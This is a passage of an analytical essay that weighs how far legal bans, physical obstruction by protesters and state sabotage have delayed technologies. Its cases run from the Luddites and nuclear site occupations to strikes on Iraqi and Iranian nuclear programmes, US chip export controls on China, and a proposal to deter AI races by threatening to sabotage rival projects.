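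Substitutes can also help a ban last by taking over part of the market. Swiss solar panels produced more than 2 terawatt-hours last winter, according to Le News, as much as a planned expansion of hydropower is meant to add by 2040. Opponents of repealing the Swiss ban fear that new reactors would take money from solar, so a substitute can give people a reason to defend a ban. Imports also make a ban on production easier to keep, because neighbouring countries can do the producing. Switzerland bought about a fifth of its winter electricity abroad in 2025–26, and Italy has long imported power from France, much of it nuclear. But a ban that relies on such imports does less to reduce the technology's use worldwide.

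A rule is also easier to keep than to repeal, because keeping it requires no action. In Switzerland, repeal needed the approval of the government and both chambers of parliament, and now needs the voters' approval too. The FAA missed a presidential deadline by seven months and still has more rules to write. The people who would benefit from repeal may not be organised, because the companies that would have employed them do not exist. Just as the original bans followed accidents, repeal tends to need a shock, such as the energy crisis of 2022, which helped to revive interest in nuclear power.

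This advantage helps whichever rule is already in place, so it would also have protected nuclear power if the bans had never passed. It doesn't always keep a rule in place, though. Belgium's parliament voted to end the country's ban after 22 years, and Italy's parliament voted to end its exit from nuclear power after almost 40.

### Whether fifty years is long enough

Heninger thinks these precedents bear on AI. Some people fear that a very long halt would leave humanity poor or doomed, or would need a world police state to enforce it. The blogger Scott Alexander, for example, has written that without AI he expects the future to be "short and grim". Heninger replies that ordinary regulation stalled one industry while others carried on, and might do the same to AI. Training the most capable systems takes a lot of compute, and only one or a few companies can do some steps of chipmaking, though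 he grants that researchers can work on AI remotely and easily copy a finished system.

His examples are less comforting than he suggests. People who lost nuclear power could burn coal, and Europeans who refused to grow modified crops could import them, so few had a strong reason to break the rules. A worldwide halt on the most capable AI would leave nowhere to import it from, although weaker systems could substitute for some uses. Supporters of the nuclear rules could also get what they wanted at home without binding every country.

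Heninger says that most of the historical evidence concerns global pauses of about fifty years, and that there is much less evidence about pauses of a thousand years. He argues that an institution can last a thousand years only if it survives for a generation and the next generation is then persuaded to keep it. Belgium fits his argument rather well, because its parliament dropped the law about a generation after passing it.

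A ban that ends after fifty years is consistent with the postponement argument's forecast that no ban lasts for ever, but it can still count against the claim that delay matters little. Most people who were adults when America banned supersonic flight over land will have died before an airliner can use the new rule. Any protection from noise or loss of fast travel that the ban brought them therefore lasted for the rest of their lives.

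Economists would make a similar point by discounting. At 3% a year, a permanent benefit that starts fifty years late is worth 23% of the same benefit starting now. The delay removes 77% of the value, and a permanent ban would remove the other 23% too. At 1% a year the delay removes 39%, so the result depends on the weight given to the distant future. At either rate, the loss is too large to call the ban pointless, whether or not the technology was worth having.

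Ending a ban also does not show that the technology was inevitable, because someone still has to build it. In Italy and Switzerland, nobody has yet committed the money. The postponement argument would have stronger evidence if a technology returned quickly once it was legal and reached roughly the level it would have reached without the ban. Recombinant DNA came close to doing this after its seven-month moratorium. None of the commercially banned technologies covered here has done so, though cost and weak demand would have kept some of these industries small even without a ban.

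## Whether protesters can stop a technology by physical obstruction

Opponents who cannot get a law passed sometimes turn to direct action, which police or soldiers usually end eventually. Obstruction has a lasting effect only if it changes what the owner can do or wants to do after the protesters have gone.

### How a short obstruction could have a long effect

Protesters can destroy something that is costly to replace. This hurts owners most when they are poor or depend on a single prototype or experiment. A rich company with insurance can often replace a broken machine in weeks.

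Protesters can also make a project more expensive by delaying it. A company that borrows to build a power plant owes interest throughout construction but earns nothing until the plant opens. If it has already borrowed $5 billion at 8% interest, a year's delay costs $400 million, not counting extra wages or security. A four-year delay costs about $1.8 billion, because the unpaid interest also accrues interest.

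Protesters can also delay a project until political or economic conditions turn against it. During the delay, a government may lose an election, an accident elsewhere may alarm voters, or demand for the product may fall. Protesters don't have to cause any of these events, as long as the project is still unfinished when one happens.

Owners don't always stop when costs rise. Money already spent can't be recovered, so a company should compare only what it still has to spend with what the plant will be worth. Suppose a $5 billion plant will be worth $6 billion when it opens, and the company expects protests to delay the opening by four years. At a discount rate of 8%, $6 billion in four years is worth $4.4 billion now. The company should drop the project if it would have to spend the whole $5 billion now, but carry on if it has only $1 billion left to spend. Obstruction is therefore much more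 likely to stop a project near its start, or to deter the next investor, than to stop a project that is nearly complete.

### The Luddites

Between 1811 and 1816, English textile workers who claimed to follow a mythical leader, Ned Ludd, broke machines in three regions. In the Midlands, knitters destroyed about 1,000 stocking frames in the first year. They objected to low pay, to employers who hired untrained workers, and to shoddy stockings that undercut their own. They did not object to the frame itself, a machine more than 200 years old that they used every day. The historian Eric Hobsbawm later called this "collective bargaining by riot", and some employers raised wages for a while.

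Elsewhere, protesters objected to the machines themselves. In Yorkshire, skilled croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth by hand, attacked the shearing frames that were replacing them. In Lancashire, crowds attacked mills that used power looms.

The government sent about 12,000 troops against the Luddites, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. That April, defenders of a Yorkshire mill fatally shot two attackers, and later that month Luddites murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall. The authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. John Heathcoat moved his lace business to Devon after a raid on his Loughborough factory in 1816, and went on making lace by machine.

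According to figures quoted in E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), Yorkshire had 100 pairs of machine-driven shears in 1806 and 1,462 in 1817, by which time about a third of the croppers were out of work. Britain had roughly 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 100,000 twenty years later. The Luddites may have delayed some purchases, but trade was also poor in 1811 and 1812, so manufacturers had little reason to expand.

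### The Swing riots

Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, gave farm labourers up to half their winter income. A horse-driven machine let each worker thresh about five times as much. In 1830 labourers across southern and eastern England began breaking these machines, often after sending threatening letters signed "Captain Swing". They attacked 514 machines in the second half of the year, in a wave of more than 3,000 riots that also included arson and looting. The army put down the rising, and the courts passed 252 death sentences. The authorities carried out 19 of them and transported about 500 people to Australia.

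In *Captain Swing* (1969), Hobsbawm and George Rudé argued that the labourers had nonetheless succeeded where the Luddites failed, because threshing machines did not return on the old scale. This is plausible because labour was so cheap that a machine saved a farmer little, and some magistrates urged farmers to give theirs up. A manufacturer whose competitors were buying power looms could not give up his machines so easily.

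In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) compared 9,674 parishes to test whether threshing machines had caused the unrest. They located the machines by searching 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned one and by consulting agricultural surveys. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of the others.

This comparison could mislead, since farmers who feared trouble may have avoided buying a machine. The economists therefore compared parishes by soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which farmers grew less often on heavy clay. Before 1830, parishes with more clay had about as much unrest as the others. In 1830 those parishes had fewer machines and fewer riots, which suggests that the machines were a cause. The link between machines and riots was about three times as strong far from manufacturing towns, where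 a labourer who lost his winter work had few other jobs available.

That explains why people rioted but not whether rioting worked. An earlier version of the study, the discussion paper *Rage Against the Machines*, made the stronger claim that adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had riots. The published article omits this claim, so it only weakly supports Hobsbawm and Rudé. Advertisements would also be a poor guide to adoption after 1830, because a farmer who kept a machine had good reason not to publicise it. Even before the riots, they missed most machines. Labourers attacked threshers in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those parishes had appeared in the advertisements.

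Threshing machines spread faster after 1835, as farms needed more labour, and faster still after 1850, as workers left for the towns. If the riots delayed the machines, the delay was probably between five and twenty years in most places. Farmers then brought machines back because they were short of workers, so the machines threatened fewer livelihoods. A fifteen-year delay would have let a labourer of 45 keep threshing by hand for most of his remaining working life, though the men transported to Australia did not benefit.

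### Three occupied nuclear sites

In February 1975 opponents of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in south-western Germany, occupied the site the day after work began. Police removed them, but about 28,000 people came back within days, and some stayed until the autumn. A court stopped construction in 1977 by demanding stronger protection around the reactor. An appeals court overturned that ruling in 1982. The following year the state's premier, Lothar Späth, said the region would not need the electricity until 1993, and the plant was never built.

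Protesters occupied the site of a planned nuclear power plant at Kaiseraugst, Switzerland, for eleven weeks from April 1975 and left after the government agreed to talks. The project then went through a decade of inquiries and votes. Parliament abandoned it in 1988, two years after the Chernobyl accident, and the state paid the owners 350 million francs in compensation.

Both occupations began before much had been built, and both had strong local support. They kept the sites empty long enough for judges, voters and falling demand to end the projects. But the companies had other sites. New reactors opened in 1984 and 1989 in the German state where the Wyhl plant had been planned, and Switzerland opened one at Leibstadt, farther up the Rhine, in 1984.

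About 2,000 people occupied the construction site of the nuclear plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire, in the spring of 1977. Police arrested 1,414 of them within a day or so, and construction continued. The owners cancelled the second of the two reactors in 1984. They finished the first in 1986 but could not run it at full power until 1990, mainly because officials in neighbouring Massachusetts refused to help plan an evacuation. A 1979 New Hampshire law also barred the utility from charging customers for the plant before it produced electricity, and the main owner went bankrupt in 1988.

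Delay made the Seabrook plant ruinously expensive, but the occupation caused little of that delay. According to Williams's *Anti-Nuclear Protest in America*, some American groups fought nuclear power in licensing hearings and state ballots, while others took non-violent direct action at the sites. The occupiers may have helped the groups working through hearings and ballots by making Seabrook famous, although nobody can say how much.

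### Obstruction, courts and demand

Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) compares anti-nuclear movements in four democracies and classifies each state by how open it was to new demands and how well it could carry out its policies. Honda's *Political Process Approach* (1997) explains that Kitschelt expected opponents to work through official channels in open states and to turn to confrontation in closed ones. The table shows those expectations alongside Kitschelt's figures for nuclear plant delays.

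| Country | Open to new demands | Ability to carry out policy | Expected style of protest | Average delay by 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Weak | Official channels | 86 months |
| West Germany | No | Weak | Confrontation | 56 months |
| Sweden | Yes | Strong | Official channels | 26 months |
| France | No | Strong | Confrontation | 16 months |

The delays were longest in the two states that had trouble carrying out their policies, which suggests that confrontation was not the main cause. One of them, the United States, had less confrontation than France. French protesters fought the police at several sites, and a protester died at Malville in 1977, but the government kept building.

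Courts explain some of the difference, mostly because they slowed projects down. Kitschelt notes that no appeals court in the United States or West Germany had permanently revoked a nuclear licence. Lawsuits alone were not enough, since *Political Frames and Legal Activity* finds that opponents in France also brought a considerable number in the 1970s. More depended on whether a suit or a vote could hold up construction. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* attributes the delays in Germany to the courts and the federal system, and those in Switzerland to direct democracy.

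The delays also include time lost to weak demand and stricter regulation, which were holding up American plants regardless of the protests. The 86 months are therefore an upper limit on the delay that the American opposition caused by all its methods together.

Honda reports that critics found the scheme too simple. A country's institutions barely change from one decade to the next, so they can't explain why a movement grows or fades. Policy may also depend more on the established parties than on how easily outsiders can reach them.

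A broader comparison supports some of this criticism. In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb estimated the share of planned reactors that never ran or had to close in each of 18 countries up to the Chernobyl accident. Stronger movements did not win significantly more cancellations. Conflict among politicians over nuclear power was most closely linked to cancellations, and hostile public opinion also mattered. Opponents did best in Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, which had no nuclear plants yet and so had little money to lose by stopping. Among the other 14 countries, open institutions made cancellations more likely, as Kitschelt would expect.

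Kolb argues that disruption forces concessions only when politicians are divided and afraid of losing votes. Otherwise governments ignore the protesters or arrest them. In France, for example, years of fierce local resistance failed to change national policy, but the newly elected president, François Mitterrand, cancelled the planned reactors at Plogoff, in Brittany, in 1981. The rest of the French programme shrank only slightly, and Kolb attributes that reduction to expected overcapacity.

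Eighteen countries are a small sample, and Kolb scored the strength of each movement himself on a scale from zero to four. His outcome measure also includes reactors that utilities may have cancelled because demand fell. His evidence that protesters caused the cancellations is therefore weaker than his evidence of where they happened.

### Lemóniz

Opponents of Lemóniz, a two-reactor nuclear plant near Bilbao in northern Spain, held huge peaceful marches, but the Basque separatist group ETA also attacked the project. ETA killed two workers, Alberto Negro and Andrés Guerra, in 1978 and a third, Ángel Baños, in 1979. In 1981 it kidnapped the chief engineer, José María Ryan, demanded the plant's demolition and then murdered him. In May 1982 it murdered the project's director, Ángel Pascual Múgica. An ETA member also died after an attack on the site's guards, and in 1979 a police officer shot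 dead a protester, Gladys del Estal, at an anti-nuclear gathering in Navarre.

The company stopped work after Pascual's murder and never resumed. A Socialist government, elected that October, then imposed a moratorium on five unfinished reactors, two of them at Lemóniz. Spain's electricity companies were deep in debt, and demand had grown more slowly than they had planned for. Spain also abandoned the other three reactors, which were in regions where ETA had not waged such a campaign. So the second reactor at Lemóniz, at least, might well have been abandoned even without ETA's campaign.

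The first reactor was nearly finished, and companies seldom abandon a plant at that stage. Spain completed several others in the 1980s. Leaving aside whether killing could be justified, it probably helped to stop this reactor by making staff afraid to work there. But there was also a mass movement, a change of government and a surplus of electricity, and Spain went on producing nuclear power elsewhere. Electricity customers paid compensation for the abandoned reactors until 2015.

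### Trials of modified crops

From the late 1990s, activists in Britain, France, Germany and other countries destroyed experimental plots of genetically modified crops. In a 2012 survey, Marcel Kuntz, a French plant scientist who supports the technology, counted about 80 attacks on publicly funded experiments. Destroying a plot can delay an experiment by a year, because researchers have to wait for the next growing season to try again.

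Applications for field trials in the European Union fell by about three quarters between 1998 and 2001. Over the same years, governments blocked new approvals and supermarkets removed genetically modified ingredients from their own brands. A company had little reason to test a crop it could not sell, so the attacks can explain only part of the fall.

Protesters' effect on costs is easier to see. Thomas Bernauer and colleagues (2011) studied Swiss trials of modified wheat, which vandals had attacked in 2008. For every euro the project spent on research, it spent 78 cents on security. At Rothamsted, an English research institute, a wheat trial that began in 2012 cost about £730,000 for the experiment and more than £2.2 million for fencing and other security. The researchers finished the trial, which showed that the wheat they had hoped would repel aphids did not do so in the field.

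Public research probably suffered most. A large seed company can test its crops in Argentina or the United States, but a university with a national grant usually has to work at home. The attacks may therefore have left more of the research to the big companies that many of the activists distrusted. To protect their trials, Swiss scientists have run them since 2014 at a permanently guarded site near Zurich, paid for by the state.

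### Dakota Access

The Dakota Access pipeline carries oil about 1,170 miles from North Dakota to Illinois. In 2016 members of the Standing Rock Sioux tribe, who feared for their water supply and sacred places, set up camps near where it would cross the Missouri River. Thousands of supporters joined them. In December the Obama administration withheld the last permit the company needed. President Trump reversed that decision after taking office in January 2017, police cleared the main camp in February, and the pipeline began commercial service on 1 June.

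The company had planned to start operating the pipeline by the end of 2016, so the delay was about five months. It told a court that each month of delay cost more than $80 million. That was expensive even for a $3.8 billion project, but most of the pipe was already in the ground, and finishing the pipeline was still clearly worthwhile. By 2021 the owners had raised its capacity from about 570,000 barrels a day to 750,000.

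The tribe kept fighting in court. In 2020 a judge ordered the pipeline to shut down while officials studied its environmental effects, but a higher court let the oil keep flowing. Obstruction can evidently become more expensive for protesters too. The pipeline's owner sued Greenpeace over the protests, and in 2025 a North Dakota jury awarded the company more than $660 million, which a judge later cut by nearly half.

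Protesters delayed the project until politics changed, but the change went against them. Opponents who rely on delay need some reason to expect the next government or court to be friendlier.

### Stopping a project and stopping a technology

| Target | What happened to it | What happened to the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Yorkshire shearing frames | Owners installed many more | It replaced hand cropping |
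| English threshing machines | Some farmers gave theirs up | It spread faster after 1835 |
| Wyhl and Kaiseraugst | Nobody built them | Other reactors opened in both countries |
| Seabrook | One reactor opened and one did not | American construction had already slowed |
| Lemóniz | Abandoned with one reactor nearly finished | Spain completed other reactors |
| European crop trials | Fewer trials, at higher cost | Farmers elsewhere planted modified crops |
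| Dakota Access | Opened about five months late | Companies kept building pipelines |

Obstruction stopped particular projects several times, but it never stopped a technology worldwide in these cases. By itself, it typically delayed projects by days or months. Delays lasted years when people with formal power, such as judges, regulators or a divided government, supported the protesters' cause. Obstruction was most effective where little money had been spent and the project was only marginally profitable.

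The threshing machine fits this pattern least well, because the labourers had no vote and the government crushed them. But the labourers had an advantage because farmers gained little from the machines. Owners who stood to gain a great deal, such as those with power looms, repaired the damage or moved.

Seven famous cases cannot prove such a rule. They have the same weakness as Kelly's list of bans, and Kolb complains that scholars have also mostly studied strong or successful movements.

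### Why both sides exaggerate

Movements have good reason to claim victories, since supporters give more time and money to a cause that seems to be winning. In a history, the Swedish group Folkrörelsestudiegruppen calls the German anti-nuclear resistance "quite successful" because fewer than twenty of more than a hundred planned plants were built. The group also credits worldwide resistance with the stagnation of the nuclear industry after 1980.

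But those plants were planned when forecasts assumed rapid growth in demand. If planners expect electricity use to grow by 7% a year for twenty years and it grows by 3%, the country needs 72% less new capacity than they planned, even without protests. Slower growth in demand could account for most of the German reactors that were planned but never built. Protest may still have determined which ones were dropped, and whether the total was twenty or thirty.

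Opponents of a movement have the reverse incentive. A company that gives in to a blockade invites another, so it may prefer to blame the market. A politician who backs down can cite a forecast to avoid the embarrassment of admitting defeat. Späth's statement about Wyhl may have been sincere, but he would have had reason to make it even if it wasn't. People who favour a technology like to cite the Luddites, whose name now means hopeless resistance to progress, and seldom mention Captain Swing.

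A company that plays down an obstruction in a press release may call it ruinous in a legal filing, because it has to show serious harm to win damages or an urgent ruling. Construction schedules, loan agreements and minutes written before a dispute became public are better evidence than what either side said afterwards.

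## Whether one state can hold back another's programme

States can obstruct a programme with air forces, spies and trade controls. Protesters have none of these, so if a state gains only a year or two, they can hardly expect to gain more against a programme whose owner is equally rich and determined. Most of the evidence concerns nuclear weapons, but since 2022 the United States has also tried to hold back China's AI developers by denying them chips.

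### Osirak

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that was not yet running. Israel's government said the raid had kept Saddam Hussein from getting an atomic bomb. Iraq never built one, and people who favour strikes on nuclear programmes have cited the raid ever since.

Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. She found that the attack triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. It also forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route, and the new programme was grossly inefficient. Even so, ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build nuclear weapons.

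By her account, Iraq's nuclear programme was basically drifting by the time of the raid, and political support for a weapons option was "inconsistent at best" (*Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, The National Interest). The reactor was also poorly designed for making bomb material. If Iraq had misused it, its foreign suppliers would probably have stopped delivering fuel.

The raid therefore made a bomb harder to build but made Saddam want one more. Whether it caused a delay depends on what he would have done without the raid. Iraq was at war with Iran until 1988, and he might have started a weapons programme anyway, in which case losing the reactor may have set him back years. If the programme had instead continued without clear direction, the raid brought an Iraqi bomb closer, an effect Hirschman called perversity. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence favours the second possibility,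 but nobody can know what Saddam would have decided later in the war.

### Attacks since 1941

Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states attacked nuclear facilities or materials. Kreps and Fuhrmann studied whether such attacks affect proliferation in *Attacking the Atom* (2011), and report in a later summary, *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), that some did hinder the target. Most of the attacks took place during wars already under way. Only two had come in peacetime when they wrote, Israel's raid on Osirak and its destruction of a Syrian reactor in 2007.

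They found that attacks worked better when the target kept its programme in one place and the attacker knew where everything was. It also helped if the target depended on foreign suppliers, because a strike could scare them away. France, for example, refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme after the 1981 strike. Syria is probably the best evidence that a strike can work, since it never rebuilt its reactor. But Syria had relied on help from North Korea, and civil war broke out in Syria four years after the strike, so the strike may not have been the only reason.

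The Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that attacks can halt a programme for a time but may make matters worse when the target state already has advanced skills. Its government may move the work underground while the attacker has a false sense of security. These conclusions rest on a few cases that are not typical of nuclear programmes in general, because attackers choose targets that frighten them.

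In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought a strike on Iran was less likely than the news suggested, partly because Iran and Israel had never fought each other directly. The two countries attacked each other directly in 2024, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

### Iran since June 2025

Officials gave very different estimates of how long the June 2025 strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme. An early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months. The director of the CIA said Iran would need years to rebuild several destroyed facilities, and a Pentagon spokesman estimated a delay of one to two years. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

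These officials were partly measuring different things. Iran might need years to replace everything it had lost, but it could make one bomb without replacing all of it. It already had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far from the 90% used in weapons. With further enrichment, that would be enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's estimate, and nobody has shown that the strikes destroyed it.

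Before the strikes, US intelligence agencies believed that Iran could build a bomb within three to six months of deciding to, according to Ynetnews' *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. After the strikes, they estimated it would take nine months to a year. The delay is about six months, measured between the midpoints of the two ranges.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a second and much larger war, partly to stop Iran from getting a nuclear bomb. Two months later, the estimate of how long Iran would need to build one was still nine months to a year. American forces had mostly attacked Iran's conventional forces, leaders and arms industry, and Iran still had its uranium as far as anyone knew. Some experts think the estimate is too short. David Albright, a former nuclear inspector, argues that Israel's killing of leading scientists destroyed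 know-how, so Iran may be less able to make a bomb that works.

All these figures measure the time from the day Iran decides to build a bomb, so they leave out any effect of the strikes on that decision, which could easily matter more than the six months. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but suppose for illustration that before the strikes Iran's leaders had a 5% chance each year of deciding to build, so that the average wait for a decision was 20 years. If the strikes add six months to the work but raise that chance to 20%, the average wait falls to 5 years, and the bomb arrives on average about fourteen and a half years sooner. Even a rise to 5.2% would cancel the delay. But if the strikes frighten the leaders and the chance falls to 4%, the average wait grows by five years.

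There are signs that the chance of an Iranian nuclear bomb has risen. Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader who had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons, died in the first attacks of the 2026 war. Iran has since come closer to debating a bomb openly. The analyst Trita Parsi, quoted in Salem and Gharagozlou's *Cornered and wounded, will Iran now go for a nuclear bomb?* (2026), says that opinion shifted dramatically because two nuclear-armed states had bombed Iran twice during negotiations. In March a commentator on state television called for Iran to build or acquire a bomb. Sharifi's *Influential Iranian Officials Openly Call For A Nuclear Bomb* reports that influential officials were openly saying the same by October.

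Despite the calls for a bomb, Iran had not decided to seek one, according to a senior Iranian source in Newsmax's *Iran Hardliners Ramp Up Calls for a Nuclear Bomb, Sources Say* (2026). Iranian officials have previously threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargaining tactic and never done so, and the louder debate may be another such tactic. The strikes have not made Iran bargain either, if that was their aim. In July, American analysts thought the continuing strikes were unlikely to soften its negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

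Fuhrmann and Kreps had expected Iran to be able to rebuild fairly quickly. But according to Bloomberg's *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (2026), Grossi told the UN Security Council on 27 October 2026 that his agency had identified no repair or reconstruction at any damaged site since June 2025. Iran may lack the means to rebuild, or its leaders may see no point in rebuilding what the same air forces could destroy again. The threat of further strikes may therefore be prolonging the delay.

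Grossi's evidence has a gap, because Iran has kept his inspectors out of most of its nuclear sites since the first strikes. They inspected almost daily before June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. In November 2026 they could not say where the 440 kilograms were, or another 8,600 kilograms of less enriched uranium. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that they also did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant Iran had declared the year before. Iran says it can't discuss new inspections while the American president threatens further attacks.

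This loss could outweigh the delay. If inspectors have a 90% chance of discovering a secret project that takes a year, it has a 10% chance of finishing unseen. If the chance of discovery falls to 30%, the project has a 70% chance of finishing unseen, and making it take six months longer lowers that only to about 59%.

Diplomacy had once produced a similar margin. American officials estimated that, under the 2015 agreement, Iran would need about a year to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, and inspectors were in place to detect an attempt. That arrangement was fragile too. The United States abandoned it in 2018, and Iran then expanded its enrichment.

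### Denying China chips

In October 2022 the United States barred the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them. It tightened the rules a year later, after the chip designer Nvidia adapted its products to stay just within them. Companies still got around the controls by smuggling chips or renting time on computers in other countries.

Some of the best evidence that the controls slowed China comes from the people they targeted. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had postponed a model after failing to train it on chips from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. An American official told Congress in 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while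 Nvidia was selling millions. China now has perhaps a seventh of the world's AI compute.

Chinese developers also found substitutes. Before the controls, they had little reason to buy a slower Huawei chip when they could have Nvidia's. The controls gave Huawei customers who had no alternative, and China's government has since pushed companies to buy from domestic suppliers. DeepSeek became famous for training good models with relatively little hardware. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, calls the controls a failure for such reasons, although he has a commercial interest in selling more chips. China had been subsidising its chip industry heavily since 2014, so it would have built some of these substitutes anyway.

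Early in 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. If Chinese developers would have caught up but not pulled ahead without American controls on chip exports, the controls delayed their best models by at most seven months on average. The delay they caused may be much shorter, since American companies had a head start. But the gap understates the chip shortage, because Chinese developers can learn from American models once these are public, and a company needs many more chips to serve millions of users than to train a single model.

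American policy has wavered as well. In 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of a chip that Nvidia had designed for China, then allowed them a few months later. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for a more powerful chip case by case, while Nvidia's newest generation stayed off limits. The Chinese government discouraged companies from depending on American chips. A Chinese buyer who expects American policy to change again has good reason to invest in substitutes even when sales are legal.

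The controls may hold back the country in second place, but the leader carries on, so the world gets AI at about the same time as it would have without them. They were never meant to delay AI everywhere.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, proposes that states restrain each other by threatening sabotage. It argues that superintelligence would let the first state to build it dominate the others militarily. AI projects are expensive, exposed and slow to replace, which makes them easier to damage than to defend. A state that saw a rival about to win would therefore sabotage the rival's project. If every state knows this, none can race ahead alone, and all have a reason to agree on terms. The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI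 Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

Some historical evidence supports the claim that states would act. Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, studied the years from 1941 to 2000 and found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers in the way earlier writers had argued. States accepted substantial risks when they thought a rival's bomb would seriously threaten them. But most of the programmes they attacked belonged to states without nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union each considered attacking China's programme in the 1960s, but neither did.

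Critics of the proposal mostly doubt that the threat is credible, because attacking a nuclear power could start a nuclear war. They also point out that a state may not be able to tell how close its rival is to a decisive advance. Outsiders can detect a nuclear test, but they might not notice such an advance inside an AI company. A false alarm could then cause the war that deterrence is meant to prevent. Under this proposal, a rival state would make the threat on its own judgement, whereas Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed using force to uphold a treaty.

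The threat's credibility depends partly on how much an attack would achieve. Suppose a state sees a 50% chance that its rival will succeed and dominate it. It rates that loss at 100 and the expected retaliation for an attack at 30. If an attack would stop the rival for good, it would avert an expected loss of 50, more than the 30 from retaliation, so the threat is believable. If an attack would only delay the rival, and the extra time would lower the chance of domination from 50% to 35%, it would avert an expected loss of 15, less than the 30 from retaliation. The rival can make the same calculation, so it has little reason to stop. Deterrence of this kind therefore works only if an attack would do much more than delay the rival.

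### How long the loss of compute might last

A computer model published in 2026 gives a rough estimate of how long attacks on compute alone would delay a country's progress to superintelligence. Its inputs are a guess at how much compute superintelligence requires, a forecast of how much the United States and China will have, and an assumption about how quickly better algorithms reduce the amount needed. In the model, algorithms improve faster when researchers have more compute for experiments. The modeller then removed part of a country's compute and compared when the country reached superintelligence with and without the loss.

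In the scenarios, even extensive attacks delayed a country's development of superintelligence by only about one to five years, and by no more than three if the country was already within a year of its goal. The country keeps acquiring new chips, its researchers keep working on the surviving hardware, and nobody can destroy what they have already learned.

The country can also pool its remaining compute. In the model, the government gives 90% of the surviving compute to the leading developer, which uses all of it for AI research. This nearly offsets the damage from some attacks, and after the weakest ones the leading developer has more compute than before. For example, a leader that starts with 20% of the country's compute and spends 37% of its share on serving customers has 12.6% of the national total left for research. If an attack destroys half the country's compute and the government gives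 the leader 90% of the rest, the leader has 45% of the original total for research, more than three times what it was using before.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the country keeps racing no matter what. Private investors would probably be reluctant to pay for buildings that a foreign power had just shown it was willing to destroy, so the government would have to replace their money. The delay would be longer if it didn't, if an attack killed or frightened away skilled people, whom the model leaves out, or if a wider war wrecked the economy. The delay would be shorter if researchers could improve algorithms with little compute, or if superintelligence needs less compute than the modeller assumed. Figures for China's compute are especially uncertain. Iran has not visibly hurried to rebuild, so it is risky to assume that every country would.

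The years gained might also be less useful for making AI safe. After an attack, a government would probably move its AI work into secret, protected sites and put soldiers or spies in charge. In the earlier example of how delay can reduce risk, three years of preparation at *r* = 0.1 cut a 10% chance of disaster to 7.4%. If secrecy and hostility reduced *r* to 0.02, the chance would fall only to 9.4%.

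### When pressure delays and when it hardens resolve

Pressure delays a programme when the target cannot replace what it has lost. Syria could not easily get another reactor, and China cannot yet make enough advanced chips. The pressure also made China more determined to become independent, but building up its chip industry still takes time.

An attack carries the greatest risk of hardening a government's resolve to build a bomb when the government has not made up its mind, which is also when attackers are least sure that a weapons programme exists. Saddam had no weapons programme before the 1981 raid, so the raid could greatly strengthen his resolve to start one. Iran's leaders had for years kept the ability to build a bomb without building one, so a strike could likewise persuade them to build it. If a government is already doing all it can to build a bomb, an attack still destroys equipment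 and has less room to strengthen its resolve.

Who applies the pressure also matters. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their nuclear programmes at the insistence of the United States, which also protected them, so complying did not leave them defenceless. Iran faces the same demand from the countries that bombed it. If its leaders expect further attacks whether or not they comply, the threat gives them no reason to comply and a fairly good reason to want a deterrent. Mohammad Eslami, Iran's nuclear chief, says Iran built its underground sites because of the threat of American and Israeli attack, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). His explanation is believable, though he has an interest in blaming Iran's enemies.

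The AI projects of the United States and China would be especially hard to stop by force, because both countries are rich, both can rebuild, and neither relies on the other for protection. A threat might still bring them to negotiate, but each would have to believe that it would be safe after agreeing to stop.

Iraq's programme ended only after the Gulf War of 1991. Even then, bombing had limited success because, as Fuhrmann and Kreps note, the attackers did not know which facilities existed or where they were. But the ceasefire required a defeated Iraq to admit inspectors, who found and dismantled the programme over several years. In Iran, by contrast, the strikes have so far driven the inspectors out.

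## How direct action compares with law and advocacy

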